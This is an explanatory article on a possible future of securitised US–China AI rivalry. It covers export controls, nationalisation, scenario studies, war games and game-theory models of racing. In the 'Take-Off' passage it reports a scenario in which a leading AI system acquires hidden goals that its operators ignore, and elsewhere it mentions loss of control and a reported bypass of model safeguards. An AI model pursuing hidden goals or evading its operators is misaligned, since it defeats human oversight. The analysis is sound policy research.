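# AI rivalry under national security control: cyber-conflict, drone warfare, export and travel controls, nationalisation and surveillance

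## What the scenario describes and what securitisation means

AI rivalry under national security control is a possible future in which governments treat artificial intelligence as a matter of national security and barely cooperate on it. In this scenario, states hack into one another's AI projects to spy and to sabotage, and they build up large forces of drones. They restrict exports of AI chips and models, and travel by the researchers who know how to make them. They take control of their own AI companies by owning them or by deciding what they may release and to whom. They also search for unauthorised AI projects. The scenario combines elements from several scenario studies, and governments had already tried some of those elements by December 2026.

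### What a state can try to hold

The AI in this scenario is general-purpose, meaning the same system can draft a contract, write software and plan a series of actions. A frontier model is among the most generally capable of its time. Developers build one by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Compute is the usual word for the computing power used to train or run a model, and it is counted in chips or arithmetic operations.

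Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights therefore has the model, and copying them takes only a file transfer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, and no government can recall it once copies have spread. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release such models, says they are only a few months behind closed ones.

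A leading AI system needs data, skilled people and compute, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Much of the data comes from the internet, so a state can do little to withhold it. A state can more easily control chips, skilled people and the weights of a trained model. Chips pass through customs and fill large buildings, people need passports and visas, and weights sit on servers that someone can guard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American policy on very powerful AI, accordingly discusses the security of compute, the security of information and the immigration of AI scientists.

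This control is incomplete, though. Developers have learned to spread training over several data centres, so fewer projects depend on one big site. They can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" and doesn't require the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation does not directly advance the frontier, since it requires a stronger model to copy from. A state that guards its chips, people and weights may therefore keep its lead but have a rival close behind.

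### Two axes, four combinations

Futures of this kind vary in how far governments treat AI as a security matter and how far they cooperate over it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes the level of cooperation among its main uncertainties. Treating AI more as a security matter does not necessarily mean less cooperation.

If both are low, American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and their governments encourage them without coordinating anything. The policy writer Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, compares this to Huawei against Apple, rather than Lockheed Martin against the Chinese military aircraft maker Chengdu. Such a rivalry can be fierce and can change the world without military involvement. Companies may even be stronger than governments. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a US–China race in which private labs increasingly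 rival states in power and reach.

When security concerns are low and cooperation is high, AI looks more like an ordinary science. Researchers in Beijing and Boston write papers together and agree on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. Much of this already happens. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes international cooperation as common in AI research, including between rivals, and identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas for more. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI's risks and benefits, and an international group issued a new list of safety research priorities in Singapore. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites both.

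Arms control is the combination that people most often overlook. Governments fear frontier AI about as much as they fear enriched uranium, and that fear leads them to cooperate. They license developers at home, admit foreign inspectors and refuse chips to countries outside the agreement. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" plan, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises, is one example. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the institutions in more detail, including an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. Its stated purpose is to assure governments that frontier AI will not threaten their national security.

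The remaining case, high security and low cooperation, is the scenario itself. A government learns that a foreign laboratory is close to a breakthrough, and it has no inspectors to send and no treaty to invoke. It guards its own laboratories, stops chip sales, keeps its best researchers in the country and orders its hackers to slow the foreign project. The other government sees this and does the same. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

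Relations between states rarely sit at one point on this map. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, separates commercial AI from "state-grade" AI for armies and intelligence services, and expects states to keep cooperating on the first while remaining secretive and distrustful about the second. Max draws on Tom Casier's 2020 study of the European Union and Russia, which kept trading energy while their security relations broke down. The example is weaker now, because European governments cut most of that trade after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Max's argument allows for this, though. In Casier's account, conflict spreads to commerce through deliberate decisions such as sanctions, so commerce stays separate only as long as governments choose to leave it alone.

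A bad enough scare could also move states from rivalry to arms control, even if they remained just as afraid. Chatham House, the British policy institute, judges cooperation on AI near impossible at present and thinks durable governance may come only after a crisis.

### Securitisation in the exact sense

The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars, and its standard statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They define securitisation by what people do with the word "security". On their account, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with page references, it has four parts:

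- A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence.
- The referent object is the thing said to be under threat. Often it is the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate.
- An audience, either the public or other members of the elite, must accept the declaration.
- Exceptional measures follow, which the normal rules would not have allowed.

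An issue can thus be outside politics, within ordinary politics, where parliaments debate it and public money is spent on it, or beyond ordinary politics. Securitisation is "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". If an actor presents an issue as a threat but the audience does not accept this, the actor has made a securitising move but has not securitised the issue. The usual example is that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and suspended civil rights. The threat can be real under this definition, so someone may think frontier AI is extremely dangerous and still use the theory to describe how governments come to act on that belief.

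It is hard to say which measures count as exceptional. Floyd, a scholar of securitisation, includes the use of a state's existing security apparatus or emergency law on an issue that it has not dealt with before. Measures available under ordinary law do not count. Floyd admits that the line is harder to draw for autocracies outside concrete cases, which makes the theory harder to apply to China.

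Events in the United States in June 2026 show how well the four parts fit AI. On June 12 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards about a day earlier. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company shut the models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

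The actor and the referent object, national security, are both clear here, although Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The measure meets Floyd's test. The government relied on a 2018 export-control act and its "deemed export" rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. It is unsettled whether those rules cover someone who only types questions to a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country.

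The case fits the theory poorly on the question of audience. The order took effect before anyone outside a small circle could accept or reject it. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23. By June 27 the government had cleared some providers to use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The theory allows fellow elites to be the audience, so the administration itself could count, but the requirement of acceptance excludes very little if a handful of officials can be both speaker and audience.

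### The looser sense

People who work on AI policy mostly use "securitisation" more loosely, and for some purposes their version is more useful. Leicht admits that the term is fuzzy and treats it as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project and the building of aircraft carriers at one end, energy production in the middle, and microelectronics, computers and the internet at the other end. AI moves towards the Manhattan Project end whenever capabilities, or decisions about developing and deploying them, pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment.

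Securitisation in Leicht's sense requires neither a speech nor an emergency. A security agency that quietly acquires a veto over model releases has securitised AI in this sense, even if no minister ever mentions survival. A president who calls AI an existential threat and then does nothing has made a securitising move in the Copenhagen sense, but has left AI where it was on the spectrum. The scenario ranks high on both definitions, because the relevant people accept the alarm and control is actually transferred.

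In 2025, Leicht rated securitisation in the United States as fairly low and warned that confidently predicting it might help to bring it about. The June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days, was a clear step up. A government that can switch off a commercial model by letter has more influence over AI than it ever exercised over the personal computer.

### Militarisation, regulation and industrial policy

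Three other kinds of state involvement resemble securitisation. The first is militarisation, in which armed forces adopt a technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the Pentagon's July 2025 announcement of partnerships with frontier AI companies for national security work. The companies went on selling AI to everyone else, so this was militarisation with little securitisation. The relationship changed in March 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had sought limits on how its models could be used. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. This was an attempt to make other firms drop Anthropic too, which goes beyond the normal response of a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms and buys elsewhere.

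Regulation keeps an issue inside normal politics. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk and requires the makers of high-risk ones to show that they meet published requirements. Legislators debated it at length, and companies can challenge it in court. Although the Act is strict, it belongs to the middle stage of the scale in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, which runs from non-politicised through politicised to securitised. Security arguments can even undermine this kind of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The American government of 2026 fits that description fairly well, since it opposed AI regulation but still took two models off the market.

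In industrial policy, the state helps an industry grow. Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in compute for OpenAI, is a good example because it could easily have been securitisation instead. OpenAI stressed the geopolitical benefits, but Leicht points out that President Trump, who presented the plan, spoke almost entirely about civilian ones. Decisions about the resulting models also stayed with the company. If the government had demanded a say over who could use the new data centres, the project would have been evidence of securitisation.

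### Similar words, different institutions

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the European Union, the United States and China to find out whether governments that securitise AI at the same time end up doing the same thing. The collection covers 2023 to 2025 and includes laws, executive orders and strategy documents, among them the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

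They slid a window of 15 words along the texts and counted which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms they calculated a score, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang then linked the associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction and looked for the best-connected terms.

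All three sets of documents discuss safety and risk, but they associate these words with different terms. In the European texts, "safety" is most closely associated with "health" (0.517), and the most influential terms concern certification, such as "conformity assessment". In the American texts, "safety" is associated with "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), and the most influential terms are fields of use such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is associated with "stability" (0.242), and the labelling of AI-generated content is central. Guo and Zhang conclude that existing institutions turn similar language about threats into different objects of government: a product to certify in Europe, a system to make reliable in America, and an infrastructure to keep politically stable in China.

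The main American result is much weaker than it looks because it rests on one passage. The study found "robustness" in just 15 windows, which is what a single use of the word produces when a 15-word window moves along one word at a time. "Reliability" has the same count. The European result is stronger, since "health" occurs 83 times. Timing is also a problem, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do. They did not measure securitisation in the Copenhagen sense but assumed that all three had securitised AI, and much of what they found, especially in Europe, is ordinary regulation.

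The broader point still holds, because the institutions clearly do differ. Alarm in Washington, Brussels and Beijing does not give them a common subject to negotiate, and a treaty on "AI safety" could mean product testing to one signatory and control of online content to another. Chips are a more promising subject because inspectors can count them without first agreeing on what safety means.

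## How scenario studies and role-playing exercises picture such a world

The most detailed published version of this world is "Arms Race", a scenario that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In it, the United States and China eventually let inspectors into their data centres and chip factories, but only after a nuclear standoff over Taiwan. Other organisations have written their own versions, which differ on what starts the rivalry, which controls governments adopt and whether AI companies stay private.

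### An arms race, year by year

Özcan and colleagues sort their five scenarios by how fast AI improves and by how far a few developers dominate it. Cooperation between states can succeed or fail within a scenario, and in "Arms Race" it fails. American and Chinese leaders already believe that AI will decide military superiority, and nobody can verify what anyone else is training. In the second half of 2026, the leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that has independently found unknown flaws in widely used software. The president responds by starting a secret project in government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. The three leading American companies take part, and only 200 people know the truth about it.

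China soon finds out. Its government forms the country's AI companies into a consortium, stops them from publishing weights and plans to move researchers to a new site near the Three Gorges Dam. American export controls leave it short of chips, so its Ministry of State Security decides to steal the weights of American models. It waits until the models are better because it expects to get only one chance. The theft succeeds in 2027 with help from an insider who has worked at the company for two years. The American government keeps the theft quiet, looks into the finances and personal ties of employees at the top AI firms, and stops European manufacturers from selling chipmaking tools to China. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts off much of the Chinese project's power and delays it by a month.

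By July 2028, Chinese leaders expect the United States to reach superhuman AI before 2029. That month they propose that both countries pause military AI, and they link the offer to Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not check whether China was complying.

The story has two endings. In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, thousands of American drones take off from hidden stores, and each side strikes the other's data centres. In "Multipolar World", Chinese ships surround the island, China threatens nuclear action, and both governments back down. Third-party auditors then monitor a truce that nobody fully trusts, and the world settles into three blocs, one of them European. In its first draft, the Centre for Future Generations assumed that state-backed competition would lead to acute conflict. It added the second ending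 late, after outside experts argued that governments might choose a long, wary standoff instead.

### British, American and Canadian versions

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* scores each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Even at the highest cooperation score, states agree on shared standards but continue to compete and militarise AI, so the scale does not cover strict arms control.

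Two of the five British scenarios are relevant here. In "Take-Off", which scores 5 for capability and 1 for cooperation, AI takes over much of its own development and then, from 2029, outperforms experts at almost everything. The US government has merged the leading companies into a public–private partnership, and China has fully nationalised its AI sector. America's closest intelligence allies, the Five Eyes countries, get limited access to the leading systems several months after the US government does, and the public gets them several months after that. The leading system has acquired hidden goals, but its operators dismiss the warning signs, partly because they are in a race. The scenario ends in 2030, when that system is running critical infrastructure and no great-power war has yet broken out.

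In "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. The world still splits into American and Chinese spheres, states attack one another's networks, and export controls and a conflict in East Asia make compute scarce. But many companies in several countries compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones.

"Open Frontier" is hard to reconcile with a judgement by the Centre for Future Generations, which ruled out an AI arms race unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. It reasoned that governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. The British version is more convincing on this point, because an army can want AI for hacking and targeting even if the technology improves slowly. In "Arms Race" itself, a hacking demonstration makes the president act.

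*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. One response is such a halt, another is the present light-touch approach, and a third resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The fourth, the "US National Project", begins when officials realise what advanced AI would mean for national security. The US government then takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, holds other countries back and races to build systems far smarter than human experts. One possible aim is a military lead so large that the United States could impose its terms on all other countries.

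Barnett and Scher list several ways for this project to fail. China might overtake it, terrorists might get hold of its models, or rivals might go to war to stop it. Progress might stall for lack of chips or ideas. The developers might lose control of the AI, or find that even superhuman AI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent. A small group might use the project to seize power, or politics might prevent the government from using what it had built. Barnett and Scher consider the project too dangerous to attempt, so their account is partly a case against it. They describe one peaceful way out, in which the project's leaders conclude that they are on a dangerous path and turn it to designing the technology for a halt.

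Canada's scenarios came out of a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, a central department of the Canadian government, for about 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, then selected five of the 30 resulting combinations.

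Two of those five involve a contest that humans still direct. In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors each control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, and the danger is a "hyperwar" that AI enables or sets off. In "Hyperpower", only one actor has such a system, and the danger is global tyranny. The actors may be states or companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, especially if it arrives soon, but they included both scenarios because some companies and policymakers aim to do so.

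*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, describes eight possible futures with artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The number of developers is central to these futures. They suggest that centralised development could give a large advantage to the United States or one of its adversaries, while dispersed development could create several centres of power or strengthen groups outside government.

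### What recurs and what is rare

The four versions with the most detail on government controls compare as follows.

| Element | "Arms Race" | "Take-Off" | "Open Frontier" | "US National Project" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Theft of weights, attacks on power supplies | A small lead could leave a rival defenceless | Frequent attacks by states | Spying on rivals, defence against sabotage |
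| Military use | Drones that work without a network | Drone swarms that need no human operator | Faster targeting, with humans still involved | A general military advantage |
| Export controls | Chips, then European chipmaking tools | Advanced chip technology | Controls that make compute scarce | Chips, perhaps also weights and algorithms |
| Control of researchers | Background checks, a single Chinese site | None | None | Perhaps a duty to report foreign travel |
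| Control of companies | Secret US partnership, Chinese consortium | US partnership, full Chinese nationalisation | Many competing companies | Nationalisation, partnership or a new state project |
| Search for unapproved projects | International auditors, after the truce | None | None | The state absorbs friendly projects and blocks others |

Cyber operations, drones and trade controls depend least on a scenario's other assumptions. All three appear even in "Slow Burn", the UK government's mildest scenario, in which AI progress stalls and cooperation gets a middling score. State ownership of companies depends on much stronger AI. Among the British scenarios, it happens only in "Take-Off", though it is a later possibility in "Transformation Economy", where two American companies dominate the market.

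Travel controls are the rarest element. Neither "Arms Race" nor any British scenario includes an order forbidding researchers to leave their country, and Barnett and Scher mention travel reporting only as an example of a rule worth studying. Searches for unapproved projects inside a country are nearly as rare. Both are measures a government takes against its own people, and most of these authors studied what governments do to one another.

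Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers read and advised each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the experts the Centre for Future Generations consulted, and they cite its scenarios in their report. The Centre felt more confident in its method after the British government published AI scenarios built in a similar way. Barnett and Scher based the "US National Project" on stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the Canadian report cites both men too. If Aschenbrenner and Amodei exaggerated how natural a state AI project would be, several of these studies may contain the same mistake.

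### Defence money and many states

In these scenarios, securitisation usually concentrates AI. A frightened government merges its AI companies, locks up their model weights and tries to stop everyone else from catching up. Chatham House described a different outcome in a 2026 paper on defence investment, in which defence money makes AI more securitised but also spreads it among many states.

"Open Frontier" comes closest to this, but there AI spreads through cheap open-weight models. The difference affects how such a world could end. The truce in "Multipolar World" works, to the extent it does, because two governments own nearly everything that needs inspecting. If twenty defence ministries were paying for their own systems, a bargain between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the armed parties.

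The two pictures may be compatible, however. A defence ministry can buy useful targeting software or drone guidance without owning a frontier model, so military AI could spread widely while two countries kept control of the most capable systems. Chatham House's picture is therefore a strong objection to stories in which Europe and India appear mainly as customers and mediators, but a weaker one to the claim that frontier AI would stay concentrated.

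### Intelligence Rising

Players in a role-playing exercise make their own decisions, unlike the characters in a written scenario, and sometimes do things the designers did not expect. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

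Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, from a visa scheme to a blockade, and divides its research effort across a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which others. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all commit before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results using dice, each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The technology at the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

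When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Blocs formed along national lines, and the players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning at the same table, though nobody had told them to. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it finishing. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. The game tracks global stability on a ten-point scale, and in the facilitators' example it starts at 7 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

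Taiwan came up often but seldom decided the outcome. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. This set Western companies back significantly and slowed AI progress, but did not stop it. "Arms Race" gives Taiwan a far larger role, since both of its endings depend on the island.

Governments mostly tried to take over companies late in the game. Chinese teams could nationalise them outright, while American teams usually settled for a public–private partnership in which the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that nationalisation solved coordination problems best, particularly when an international agreement supported it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one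 party usually cheated.

All these findings rest on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. Each listed what they remembered, and they then grouped their notes in a joint session. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were not a representative sample, since most groups heard of the game by word of mouth. The five conference games were all held at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the portrayal of China in these results largely reflects Western ideas about it.

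Some of the findings also result from the rules. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts, so the finding that nationalisation is harder in America partly reflects this rule. The rules also make companies race ahead unless governments intervene. With only two states in the game, blocs were likely to form around them, and no game could have produced Chatham House's world of many military AI powers.

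In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay its release for safety reasons, and no team ever took it. This result is more reliable because many players already knew and cared about AI safety, which should have made them more willing to delay. But they had victory conditions to meet and their decisions had no real consequences, so the result shows how strongly a race can push people to go ahead, not that real leaders would do the same. Some players did agree to pause earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced technologies in the game, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

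### What a scenario can and cannot establish

A scenario can show whether a set of assumptions fits together, though that is partly a matter of opinion. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a binding AI treaty exists and whether AI can speed up AI research. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Some were contradictory. If an American company is a year ahead of every competitor, for instance, the best Chinese developer cannot be six months behind it. The team rejected others only because it found them unrealistic, including a slow-moving arms race like the one the British study later described in "Open Frontier".

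Scenarios can also reveal interactions that people miss when they study one policy at a time. "Arms Race" gives an example involving Taiwan, which makes nearly all the advanced chips that American AI depends on. American export controls stop China from buying these chips, so China would lose much less than before if the factories were destroyed, while the United States would lose as much as ever. The controls therefore give China less reason to avoid attacking Taiwan.

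No scenario can supply a probability. Suppose a story needs eight steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true in full. Counting scenarios does not give a probability either. Experts originally picked the UK government's five futures for variety, so the fact that three of them score 2 or lower for cooperation does not make the chance of poor cooperation 60 per cent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme cases, arguing that governments neglect them.

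Neither the British nor the European study gives likelihoods. The UK government argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That is a fair reason not to put a number on an entire future, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each one, and that decision implies odds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota come close to admitting this when they argue that even a five per cent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to plan for it.

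Forecasters can more reasonably put odds on single steps than on whole scenarios, and anyone can check whether those steps happen. British officials who use the scenarios are told to ask what they would need to monitor to tell which future is approaching. One clear marker in "Arms Race" is that Chinese companies stop publishing model weights in the second half of 2026. They had not stopped by December.

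## Why states would compete rather than cooperate

States could end up in this scenario even if no government wanted to dominate the others. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. AI will shift power decisively towards the state that leads in it.
2. A lead will last, or grow by itself.
3. A state cannot verify what its rival intends.
4. If one state holds back alone, its rival will exploit this.

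A government that accepts all four has reason to race even if it would prefer a world in which nobody did.

### Weak points in the four premises

Nuclear weapons are the main difficulty for the first premise. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The AI would have to destroy a rival's arsenal in a single strike or stop everything the rival launched in reply, and nobody could test either plan in real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from computer networks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders think the United States is about to neutralise their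 missiles, they may race or even attack, whether or not it can do so. States might therefore race even if the premise is false. Fearon's objection also gives little reassurance to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

Leads in AI have so far been short, which counts against the second premise. Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. People who expect a lasting lead reply that once AI does much of the work of AI research, the leader's better AI will help it pull further ahead. Even if its lead stayed at six months, the gap in capability could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such rapid progress would also make racing more dangerous, because developers would have less time for caution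 and the risk of humans losing control of the resulting AI would rise.

The third premise is true of intentions, which can change. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. But a government could check what its rival does without knowing what it intends, for example by having inspectors count chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, answer that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same thing. An inspector thorough enough to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on special hardware or watermarks to make military AI recognisable. The premise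 is therefore weaker for very large training runs than for what a state does with the finished model.

The fourth premise has the most formal support. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = m(own) − ψ · m(rival), with ψ > 0

Under this definition, a state that pauses while its rival continues must lose security. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same point when it warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies seem to agree. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, observes that the safety policies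 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

The formula makes racing the right choice by assumption, because it has no term for a disaster that harms both sides. States can also sometimes offer each other benefits in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, since each does better by keeping the bargain. But states that treat AI as a security matter are unlikely to share their discoveries with a rival, so the pact is least available in this scenario.

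### The security dilemma

Jervis's essay is the standard account of the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few measures like this. Between the world wars, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country's coast and cut off its trade. The dilemma can arise without greed or hostility. If one state does want to conquer the other, they have an ordinary conflict of aims rather than a security dilemma.

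Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do, but a state that one mistake could destroy has to assume the worst. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, for example, opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

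In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI, whoever develops the most advanced systems first. A country that can withstand them has less reason to panic about falling behind.

Sarah Kreps concludes from Jervis that a faster race could be safer, provided that governments could follow its progress. Rivals cannot see one another's training data, code or private computing clusters, so she thinks the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AGI arrives. In the same collection, Brundage argues that speed itself leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's remedy also depends on information that governments would lack in a secretive race.

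### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

People use "AI race" for several kinds of rivalry. In ordinary technological competition, companies and countries try to sell better products, and many of them can prosper at once. A race in the strict sense has a finish line and a special reward for crossing it first. In an arms race, states build up their forces in response to one another, which can go on for decades without a finish.

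In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) distinguish quantitative arms races, in which states accumulate more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they try to be first with a new technology. The main dangers of a quantitative race are war and wasted money. In a qualitative race, the technology itself may also cause a disaster, for example if a germ escapes from a weapons laboratory.

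"Arms race" is the wrong term for most uses of AI. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI to electricity, which many countries can use to grow richer. It suggests that people see a few companies fighting over market share and wrongly assume that countries compete in the same way. The comparison with electricity fits office software well but is a poor fit for military hacking, where one side's success is the other's loss. Drone fleets resemble a quantitative arms race, and the pursuit of superintelligence resembles a qualitative one.

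### A worked game

A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the case where neither did. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, guards against this mistake by listing every combination of the two sides' choices.

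Suppose two states each decide whether to race for very powerful AI or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100 to a state, and being left behind is worth 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 50. If both hold back, each gets 60, since they avoid the expense and tension of a race. If either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, which is worth −100 to both. The expected payoff for a state that races alone is therefore 100(1 − p) − 100p, or 100 − 200p.

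| Outcome for one state | Expected value | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 100 − 200p | 80 | 40 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 − 150p | 35 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | −100p | −10 | −30 |

When p is 0.1, racing is better whatever the other state does. It gives 80 rather than 60 against a state that holds back, and 35 rather than −10 against one that races. Both states therefore race and get 35 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is not enough because each state gains by breaking it.

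When p exceeds 0.2, racing alone is worth less than 60, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, since 5 is better than −30. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

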